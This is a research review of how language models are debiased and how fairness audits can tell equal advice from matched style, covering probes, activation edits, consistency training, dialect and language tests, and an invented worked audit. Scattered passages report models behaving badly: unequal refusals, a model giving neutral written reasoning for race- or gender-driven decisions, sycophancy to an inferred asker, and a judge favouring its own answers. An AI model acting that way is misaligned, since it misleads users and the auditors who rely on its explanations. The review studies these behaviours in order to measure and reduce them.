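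Debiasing raised accuracy on trick questions about word overlap from 39% after ordinary fine-tuning to 75% with the most successful method. But it also made word overlap easier to extract from the model, with a probe compressing its labels by a factor of 4.8 instead of 3.2. In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, the shortcut tended to be easier to extract from models that had gained more robustness, though each correlation rested on only six to eight models. Increasing $\gamma$, which strengthens the debiasing, also made the shortcut easier to extract.

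A network may have to detect a shortcut before it can discount it, in which case the extra information would help. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. The shortcuts they studied were unrelated to social groups, and their training did not use an invariance objective. An invariance penalty works more directly against retaining the attribute. In Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier, such a penalty made the internal representations of different identity words nearly the same.

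### Retraining the last layer

A model might learn to ignore gender in all its layers, or only in the last one, which turns the activations into an answer. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) devised a test to distinguish these cases. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on debiased data, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on the original, biased data. If the bias returns, the earlier layers had kept the gender information behind it.

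One task was to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The researchers removed names and gendered words (scrubbing), or balanced the number of women and men in each occupation by discarding or repeating examples. The bias score is the correlation between an occupation's share of women and how much better the model recognises women than men in that occupation. The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. For this task, the researchers removed names (anonymisation), used counterfactual data augmentation, or did both. The score is the performance gap between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that defy them.

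| Task and training data | Compression of gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations: original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupations: balanced by discarding | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations: balanced by repeating | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupations: scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pronouns: original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Pronouns: anonymised | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
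| Pronouns: augmented | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Pronouns: augmented and anonymised | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Discarding examples to balance the data more than halved the bias in predicting occupations, but retraining one layer brought most of it back, which is direct evidence that the debiasing was superficial. Training only a new last layer on the balanced data, with RoBERTa itself left untouched, gave a bias score of just 0.15, although the representations could not have changed.

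Augmentation, the only invariance method in the table, did better than discarding examples. The pronoun gap rose from 2.3 to 3.7 points after retraining, compared with 6.1 for the model trained on the original data. Retraining therefore removed about 36% of the improvement from augmentation, compared with 83% of the improvement from discarding examples. Gender was also harder to extract after augmentation. These results count against the idea that invariance training changes only the surface, though they come from one small model and a task that didn't involve written advice.

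Scrubbing made gender hardest to extract but barely changed the bias score in the table, though it helped more on some other measures. Low extractability therefore does not guarantee fair decisions. Compression predicted bias well in the pronoun task, where it accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap. For occupations, it accounted for only 5% of the variation in the table's bias score, rising to 30% after retraining.

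### Why finding gender does not prove unfairness

A probe shows what information a classifier can extract from a model, which is different from what the model uses. A chatbot might represent the user's gender to choose the right pronoun in a reference letter, and ignore that information when explaining mortgages. A probe would detect gender in both conversations.

A general chatbot needs to represent gender to give answers that should differ by gender, such as those about the military draft, so erasing gender completely is the wrong goal. But even if a model keeps gender for good reasons, someone can train a new last layer to misuse it. The retraining test therefore measures how easily bias could return. This matters most if customers will fine-tune the model, and less for judging the answers it gives now.

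Probes can also learn the wrong thing, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove for a simplified setting. Their result holds even when gender alone would give the probe perfect accuracy. Suppose a model stores two numbers about each person, a gender score $g$ (positive for women) and a nursing score $n$ (positive for nurses). The probe learns from four kinds of people:

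| Person | $g$ | $n$ | Margin using $g$ alone | Margin using $g + n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male non-nurse | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female non-nurse | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A person's margin is their distance from the boundary between predicted women and predicted men. Both probes are always right, but common training methods favour the one whose smallest margin is larger, which here is $g + n$. The resulting "gender" probe relies on nursing as much as on gender.

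Removing a concept with such a probe can make a fair classifier unfair. If researchers delete the direction that this probe found, each person's nursing score becomes $(n - g)/2$. A job classifier that used only $n$, and was therefore fair, would have treated a woman with $g = 3$ and a man with $g = -3$ the same if both had a nursing score of 1. After the deletion, it receives −1 for her and 2 for him.

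Kumar, Tan and Sharma confirmed the danger on real text. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. But repeatedly training a probe and deleting the direction it found reduced a sentence-comparison model to guessing whenever the concept correlated with the task. On two sets of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%. Some researchers treat a drop in accuracy after removal as proof that a model was using the concept, but that inference would have been wrong in all these cases. Training the model to defeat a probe also failed to remove the concepts fully.

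As an alternative, Kumar, Tan and Sharma suggest training on counterfactual pairs and requiring both members of each pair to have the same representation, or enforcing fairness on the predictions themselves. The first is a form of invariance training, which they did not test. They note that it depends on pairs that capture every aspect of the concept.

### Editing the gender or race direction

A stronger test is to change a representation while the model is running and see whether its decision changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with models that screened job applicants. With short prompts and instructions not to discriminate, the models invited black and white applicants to interview at similar rates. When the prompts also included details such as a description of the company's culture, or an instruction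 to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, all favouring black applicants over white ones and women over men.

To find the race direction, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations on prompts about each group, took the difference and rescaled it to a vector $u$ of length 1. They then changed every activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If white applicants average 4 and black applicants 2, the edit places everyone at 3. The researchers applied it at every layer and every word, and treated gender in the same way.

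The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models to below 2.5 points, usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions using prompts that signalled race through names and explicit descriptions, but the edit also worked when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically black college. This is causal evidence that the models' decisions had depended on these directions. The edit might also remove something correlated with race, but its side effects were limited. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

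In 63 cases where changing the demographic cue flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This shows that a model can give a neutral explanation for a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks did not train the models for invariance, so the result does not show that such training hides bias.

The edit's success is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that removing one direction leaves most of the gender information behind, because a decision can depend on one direction even if a classifier could recover the attribute from others. Editing a single direction may still miss other ways the attribute affects decisions. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that information about race and ethnicity is spread across a model's internal features, and that direct and indirect cues activate stereotype-related features unevenly.

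### When a model fails to represent race

More awareness of race can sometimes reduce bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the general training that makes a model helpful and safe. They tested for explicit bias by asking the model whether it agreed with links such as "black" with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet", and for implicit bias by having it pair the words itself.

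| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment therefore reduced the most noticeable kind of bias but increased the other kind. To find out why, Sun and colleagues used the smaller 8B model and copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model leaned towards colour, while the unaligned one leaned very slightly towards race. They suggest that safety training takes effect only when the model represents the words as racial.

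Researchers tested this by inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the pairing prompts. In the aligned 8B model, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced the share to 42.4%, and fine-tuning only the early layers worked just as well. Fine-tuning the early layers also cut biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%.

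I find the evidence for harmful race blindness only moderately convincing. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, pairing it with a negative word may reflect the colour's associations rather than a belief about people. With names that signalled race, the aligned 70B model chose the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time. The fine-tuning examples also discussed discrimination at work, so they taught more than the meaning of two words. Copying activations is a cleaner test, but it removed only about 55% of the excess over the unbiased level of 50%.

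Still, the experiment illustrates a risk of invariance training. A model that learns to ignore race may lose the ability to recognise a racial stereotype and avoid it. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by neutralising race, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced it by making race more prominent, probably because their tasks differed. Race has no proper role in choosing whom to interview, so removing it from that decision is safe, but a model has to represent race to recognise that a word pairing is racist.

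### Matching attention and MLP layers

Some invariance methods act on the model's internals directly. Activation Consistency Training, for example, matches the residual stream between a prompt with a misleading hint and the same prompt without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, from June 2026, adds two losses for the components that write to that stream. Attention layers determine which earlier words influence each position, and MLP layers then process each position separately. Write $x'$ for the prompt with the hint and $x$ for the plain one, and use a superscript 0 for the model before training. If $m$ is the activation inside an MLP layer and $a$ is the distribution of attention over earlier words, the losses are

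$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos\big(m(x'),\, m^0(x)\big)\big], \qquad L_{\text{att}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(a(x'),\, a^0(x)\big)\big].$$

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both losses average over layers and over the text the prompts share. The table gives results for five open models. The second column shows how much of a hint's original influence remained on held-out questions, and the third gives scores on a separate sycophancy test from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy.

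| What training matches | Influence of hints remaining | Sycophancy on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 90% |
| Written answers (BCT) | 78% | 78% |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4% | 80% |
| MLP layers | 19% | 84% |
| Attention | 2% | 84% |

Matching the models' internals almost eliminated the influence of hints like those used in training, but the models remained highly sycophantic on the other test, so a method that changes internals can still generalise narrowly.

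The researchers also compared Gemma 3 4B before and after training, using 300 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. For each method, they averaged the change in activations to get a direction. The directions for the three internal methods were similar, with average cosines of about 0.75 in attention layers and 0.79 in MLP layers. BCT's direction was unrelated to theirs in those layers and pointed partly the opposite way in a deeper layer. Copying one residual-stream activation from the ACT model into the original model recovered 78% of the gain on questions where the hint had misled only the original, so ACT training had changed a representation that affects the answer.

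*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* concludes that BCT works through the same stream but makes a different correction. That fits Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT and ACT change a model's internals differently. However, BCT hardly worked on this model, reducing the influence of hints only from 43.6 to 41.8 percentage points, so the unusual direction of its correction may partly reflect failed training.

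The internal losses leave a gap for fairness because they cover only the text the prompts share, such as a user's job history, and not the word "woman" or the answer. The model can still attend to "woman" at every step of a long reply. This matters less in a multiple-choice test, where the answer comes immediately. In conversations where a user repeatedly rejected the model's replies, all three internal methods made frustrated responses more common, whereas BCT, which trains on the replies, nearly eliminated them.

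### The missing experiment on social attributes

No study appears to have probed a large language model before and after training it for invariance to race, gender or another social attribute. Orgad and colleagues came closest with augmentation, but they used RoBERTa, a small model that does not write advice. The 2026 work on attention and MLP layers used a modern chatbot, but trained it to ignore hints rather than social attributes.

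This experiment would be feasible with a model like the one Demir and colleagues trained. Researchers could edit the gender direction in the model's pre-training and post-training versions, where "training" means the invariance training, and compare how much the edit changes each version's advice. If training had only taught the model to match its style across genders, the edit would still change its mortgage recommendations. If training had disconnected gender from that advice, the recommendations would stay the same, but answers about sex-specific medical risks should still change. Running the same edit on a model known not to use gender would show whether the edit itself does damage.

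## Tests that tell equal substance from matched style

Most auditors cannot edit a model's activations, so they have to judge its fairness by sending prompts and reading the answers. A good test has to show both that unjustified differences have gone and that warranted differences remain. A chatbot that sends everyone the same vague reply meets only the first condition. Most tests would not detect this failure. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in 2024, 32 of them treated any difference between groups as a fault.

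### The Difference Awareness benchmark

Stanford Law School's *AI's Fairness Problem* illustrates both conditions with a tool that screens CVs. The tool should be able to tell membership in a "Women in STEM" group from membership in a "Men in STEM" group, because the two have different connotations, but it should count women's tennis and men's tennis the same.

The Difference Awareness benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half of the questions call for treating two groups differently and half call for treating them the same. One set asks whether there should be more effort to recruit black Americans, white Americans or neither group into an occupation. The expected answer is black Americans for college teachers, among whom they are heavily underrepresented, and neither for sewing machine operators, among whom the balance is fairly even.

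Four of the eight sets are about facts, such as which head coverings an American employer must allow for religious reasons. The other four depend on values. For example, someone who believes in purely formal equality would reject the expected answer about college teachers. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept and not to average across sets.

The benchmark has two scores. Let $A$ be the number of "different" questions on which the model picks the right group, out of $N$. Let $F$ be the number of "same" questions on which it wrongly picks either group. Then

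$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

Three invented models show why both are necessary:

| Invented model | $A$ (of 1,000) | $F$ (of 1,000) | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always treats groups the same | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Always treats groups differently | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Usually tells the cases apart | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

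Excessive invariance training would push a model towards the first row, where CtxtAware alone looks excellent.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and DiscrimEval, but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no higher DiffAware scores. Prompts that told models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after such a prompt, say that neither sex was. Because these were prompts rather than training, the results only suggest what invariance training might do. Demir and colleagues provide closer evidence. Their best method for written advice did worse than plain GRPO on the questions that require distinguishing between groups.

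A model with a low DiffAware score may still know the difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models decide whether a case called for equal or different treatment before answering. Of five prompting methods, this one gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The models therefore already had some of the knowledge, but correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer.

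### What each kind of test misses

| Kind of test | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The option the model picks | Everything in a written answer |
| Length and tone scores | Word counts, sentiment, hedging | The advice |
| Judge reading one answer | The answer against a rubric | Two acceptable answers that differ |
| Judge reading both answers | The two answers side by side | Differences hidden by the judge's taste for length or style |
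| Consequences | Salaries, ratings, verdicts | Explanations, respect and practical help |

Forced-choice scores also depend on question format. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from BBQ and Difference Awareness in 22 formats, which differed only in how they presented the options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. In the median case, format explained 90% of the variation in DiffAware and 55% to 61% of the variation in the two BBQ scores. These percentages compare the effect of format with the effect of rerunning the same prompt, so they do not mean that 90% of a DiffAware score is meaningless. But changing the format could move a model from one end of the rankings to the other. A developer who compares a model before and after training should therefore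 use the same set of several formats both times.

Length and tone scores have a simpler fault, which is that they don't measure the content of the advice. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* required every answer to its 30 career questions to follow a fixed structure of about 120 to 150 words. It then measured refusals, sentiment, politeness, hedging, negative tone and length, but not what the answers recommended.

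A judge who sees one answer at a time can read the advice but has nothing to compare it with. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which people recovered the answers' order of quality almost perfectly by comparing them two at a time, but barely recovered it by scoring them with a rubric. A GPT-5.4 grader's ordering was also closer to the attorneys' when it compared pairs.

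Comparing answers introduces its own biases, including a preference for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between summaries of the same article. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer summary can include more. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) separates style from substance by varying style deliberately. Four general-purpose judges of generated ideas were sensitive to style and poor at distinguishing substance. Style most affected their ratings of clarity, which is reasonable, and then of feasibility, which should not depend on how someone writes up the idea.

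A judge who likes length can hide unfairness by giving the same score to a short answer with good advice and a long answer with poor advice. The two arms of the comparison then appear equal in quality.

Even judges who look for substance can disagree about where the unfairness lies. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, studied how models explain paired situations, such as colleagues repeatedly interrupting a black employee or a white one. Two polite answers can still differ in whom they blame and whose complaint they take seriously. Han also rewrote each situation without naming a group, describing instead someone with more or less authority at work. Three scoring methods then measured the differences in the same set of answers:

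| Scoring method | Groups named | Roles described instead |
|---|---|---|
| Older overall score | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Score based on listed features | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Direct comparison of the pair | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The first method suggests that naming the groups causes most of the difference, and the other two suggest the reverse. In 12 of 32 situations, an apparent difference between named groups became less stable once Han controlled for roles or supplied explicit evidence. Some of those differences may therefore have been a response to the situation rather than to the group label. An auditor using a single judge prompt would not discover this.

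Auditors can avoid much of the argument about wording by comparing outcomes, such as a salary target or a loan decision. Each is a number or a yes-or-no answer, and it matters to the person who receives it. But many conversations don't produce such an outcome, and if the auditor forces the model to give one, the test may no longer resemble ordinary use.

### Replacing racial labels with dialect

A model trained to ignore the words "black" and "white" may still react to other signs of race, so a useful test changes something that training did not. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested dialect. The researchers gave models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy", and versions in standard American English with the same meaning, as well as unpaired tweets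 from each dialect. The prompts, which never mentioned race, asked the models to describe the writer, suggest a job, or decide a trial in which the text was the only evidence.

Across 12 versions of five models, the latest of them GPT-4, the models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English than to writers of standard English. In hypothetical trials, they convicted writers of African American English 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for writers of standard English. For murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases, compared with 22.8%. The test shows that dialect alone changed the models' decisions, although real trials are not run this way.

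Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct reference to African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

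The newer model described African Americans as a group much more favorably than the older one did, and this change was statistically significant. It rated individual writers about as harshly as before, and the small change there was not significant. This is direct evidence of a surface improvement. It is weaker evidence about invariance training, because neither model is known to have had it and the two may have differed in more than human feedback. Larger models were likewise less prejudiced when the prompt named the group but more prejudiced when it used the dialect.

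In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested a form of invariance training. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. Most differences were small or moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, and they favoured standard English. The differences grew when the models saw both tweets together, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is also asking for a side-by-side comparison.

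Naming the dialects in the prompt generally made the side-by-side differences even larger. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found less prejudice when race was explicit. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because asking what a model thinks of African Americans is different from labelling a tweet's dialect and asking how articulate the tweet is.

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give both dialect versions of each tweet the ratings it had originally given the standard English version. When the model then rated one tweet at a time, effect sizes fell for about half of the traits. When it rated tweets side by side, they fell for four traits and rose for eight, though mostly by small amounts. So training the model to give equal scores in one format did not reliably make it fairer in another, even with the same dialects, traits and rating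 scale.

The effect size that Kondapally and colleagues use can rise even when the typical tweet gets fairer treatment, because it divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. If training cuts the average difference from 0.3 points to 0.2 and the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.25, the effect size rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This could explain some of the eight increases. The measure also lets opposite differences cancel, so they report the average absolute gap within pairs as well. In the side-by-side test, Llama had larger absolute gaps than GPT-4o mini, despite its comparatively small effect sizes.

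### Changing the language of the prompt

Language is another condition that developers can easily leave out of training. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, the models wrote passages supporting a position, opposing it, and discussing the topic neutrally. A judge then compared the supporting and opposing passages, much as in Anthropic's paired prompts.

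The judge found 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven, and the supporting side got more help in the great majority of these. Opposing passages contained more hedging in every language. The models refused to write opposing passages 2.86 times as often as supporting ones, although refusals were rare and three models accounted for 84% of them. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change. "Supporting" means supporting whatever the prompt named, such as environmental policies or defence operations, so it does not always mean left-wing. On some topics, one side may have better evidence, which could justify part of the hedging.

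When Amayuelas and colleagues changed the judge, the same topics had the most uneven pairs, but the overall share of pairs rated even-handed changed. Across three judges rating a common set of pairs, that share ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. One judge apparently applied the refusal scale in reverse, since its scores fell when the others' rose. It also rated its own answers 12.9 points more favorably than the other judges did.

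The neutral passages also varied in how far they leaned toward one side. For each model, language and topic, Amayuelas and colleagues measured where the neutral passages fell on a scale defined by the model's own supporting and opposing passages. Most of the variation (88%) was among passages by the same model, on the same topic, in the same language, which they attribute mainly to how they had worded the request. A fairness test with one prompt per topic would therefore mostly measure the wording of that prompt. Of the remaining, systematic variation, language accounted for 62%, mostly in combination with topic, and the choice of model accounted for 12%.

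The study did not train any models, so it does not show that invariance training in English fails in Thai or Swahili, but it does give developers a way to check with little effort.

### Control pairs and rejected premises

If two answers differ, an auditor needs to know how much they would have differed anyway. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) includes controls for this in its test of how models analyse international conflicts. Each scenario describes one country's forces violating international law against another, and a second version swaps only the two countries. Some pairs of countries are in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, or China and the United States. The controls are pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and pairs of fictional countries.

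A judge read both answers, in both orders, and scored five kinds of inconsistency from 0 to 3. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. The researchers also reworded the opening sentence of some prompts without swapping the countries. This alone produced an average difference of 0.94 in the depth of the arguments, compared with 1.00 for swapping control countries and 1.18 for swapping countries in conflict or tension. Most of the 1.18 is therefore ordinary variation, which could be mistaken for a serious bias in argument without the baselines. Wording, severity and the assignment of responsibility showed larger increases over the controls.

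Much of the inconsistency in two models came from rejecting the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, for instance by saying that the events had not happened. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension and Qwen3.5-397B in 14.2%, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Excluding refusals and rejected premises cut Qwen3.5-122B's total inconsistency from 4.96 to 3.27 out of 15. A polite correction of the facts may sound neutral, but it leaves one country's conduct unexamined. Auditors should count such cases separately. They should also count refusals of both versions, because GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest inconsistency partly because it often refused both.

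Hiding the country names from the judge barely changed its scores, so bias in the judge towards particular countries probably did not drive the results. But a model may treat one country's attack as more plausible than another's, and the controls cannot separate that from political favouritism.

### Who the model thinks is asking

Auditors usually send questions without saying who they are, and models may guess who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the same survey questions and changed only how the asker introduced themselves. The table shows the share of 500 strongly partisan questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democratic voters' answers than to Republican voters'.

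| Introduction | Closer to Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as a university researcher made almost no difference, perhaps because the models already assume a researcher is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models said 75% of the time that the unidentified asker wanted the Democratic answer.

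A model's account of its own guess is weak evidence about what produced its answer. A simpler cause of the larger shift towards Republicans is that a model that already agrees with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has less room to move left. Even so, the experiment shows that an audit with no introduction measures how a model treats only one kind of asker. A model could treat two politicians evenly when the asker seems to be a researcher, but unevenly when the asker seems to support one of them. Auditors can check for this by repeating the same pairs with several introductions.

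### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has trained the loan chatbot from earlier to treat male and female clients alike. The training pairs differed only in the words "man" and "woman", and the penalty covered only length and sentiment. All the numbers that follow are invented. The auditor proceeds in four steps:

1. **Hold something back.** The audit includes a cue that training did not use, the client's first name, and a feature that training did not penalise, whether the answer recommends applying for the loan now.
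2. **Measure the noise.** The auditor writes 100 client cases, each with a male and a female version for both cues, and collects 50 answers to every prompt. The auditor then runs every prompt again for another 50.
3. **Score the substance blind.** A program removes names, pronouns and other signs of sex, and shuffles the answers. A judge records only whether each answer recommends applying now. People check a sample, and the auditor rewrites some answers in a longer or warmer style to confirm that the judge's label stays the same.
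4. **Compare within each pair.** For case $i$, let $p_i$ and $p'_i$ be the shares of answers that recommend applying now for the man and for the woman. The auditor reports both the average difference, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - p'_i)$, and the average gap within pairs, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$.

The judge in the third step can read one answer at a time, because it only records a fact about each answer, and those facts are then compared arithmetically.

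| Measure | Cue | Average difference (men minus women) | Average gap within pairs | Gap when the same prompt runs twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "man" or "woman" | 0 words | 6 words | 6 words |
| Length | First name | 1 word | 6 words | 6 words |
| Sentiment (0–100) | "man" or "woman" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentiment (0–100) | First name | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends applying now | "man" or "woman" | 5 points | 15 points | 8 points |
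| Recommends applying now | First name | 12 points | 24 points | 8 points |

With both cues, the answers to men and women differ in length and sentiment no more than two runs of the same prompt do. The advice differs by more than chance would explain. When each share is near 60% and based on 50 answers, chance alone produces a gap of about 8 points, but the gap is 15 points for the trained words and 24 for first names. The chatbot has learned to write to men and women in the same style, but its advice still depends on the client's sex, especially when a name is the only clue.

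The average difference for first names, 12 points, understates the problem. The chatbot recommends applying 24 points more often for the man in 75 of the 100 cases, and 24 points more often for the woman in the other 25. The auditor should check the occupations of those 25 clients. Names can also suggest class, age or ethnicity, so each case needs several names of each sex.

A separate set of questions covers warranted differences. Suppose the clients could also apply for a grant open only to businesses owned by women. Before the invariance training, the chatbot mentioned the grant in 90% of its answers about eligible women and 4% of its answers about men; afterwards, it does so in 55% and 3%. The chatbot now tells fewer eligible women about the grant, and its loan advice is still unequal. Making it ignore sex altogether would fix the loan advice, but it could then no longer use sex to decide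 when to mention the grant.
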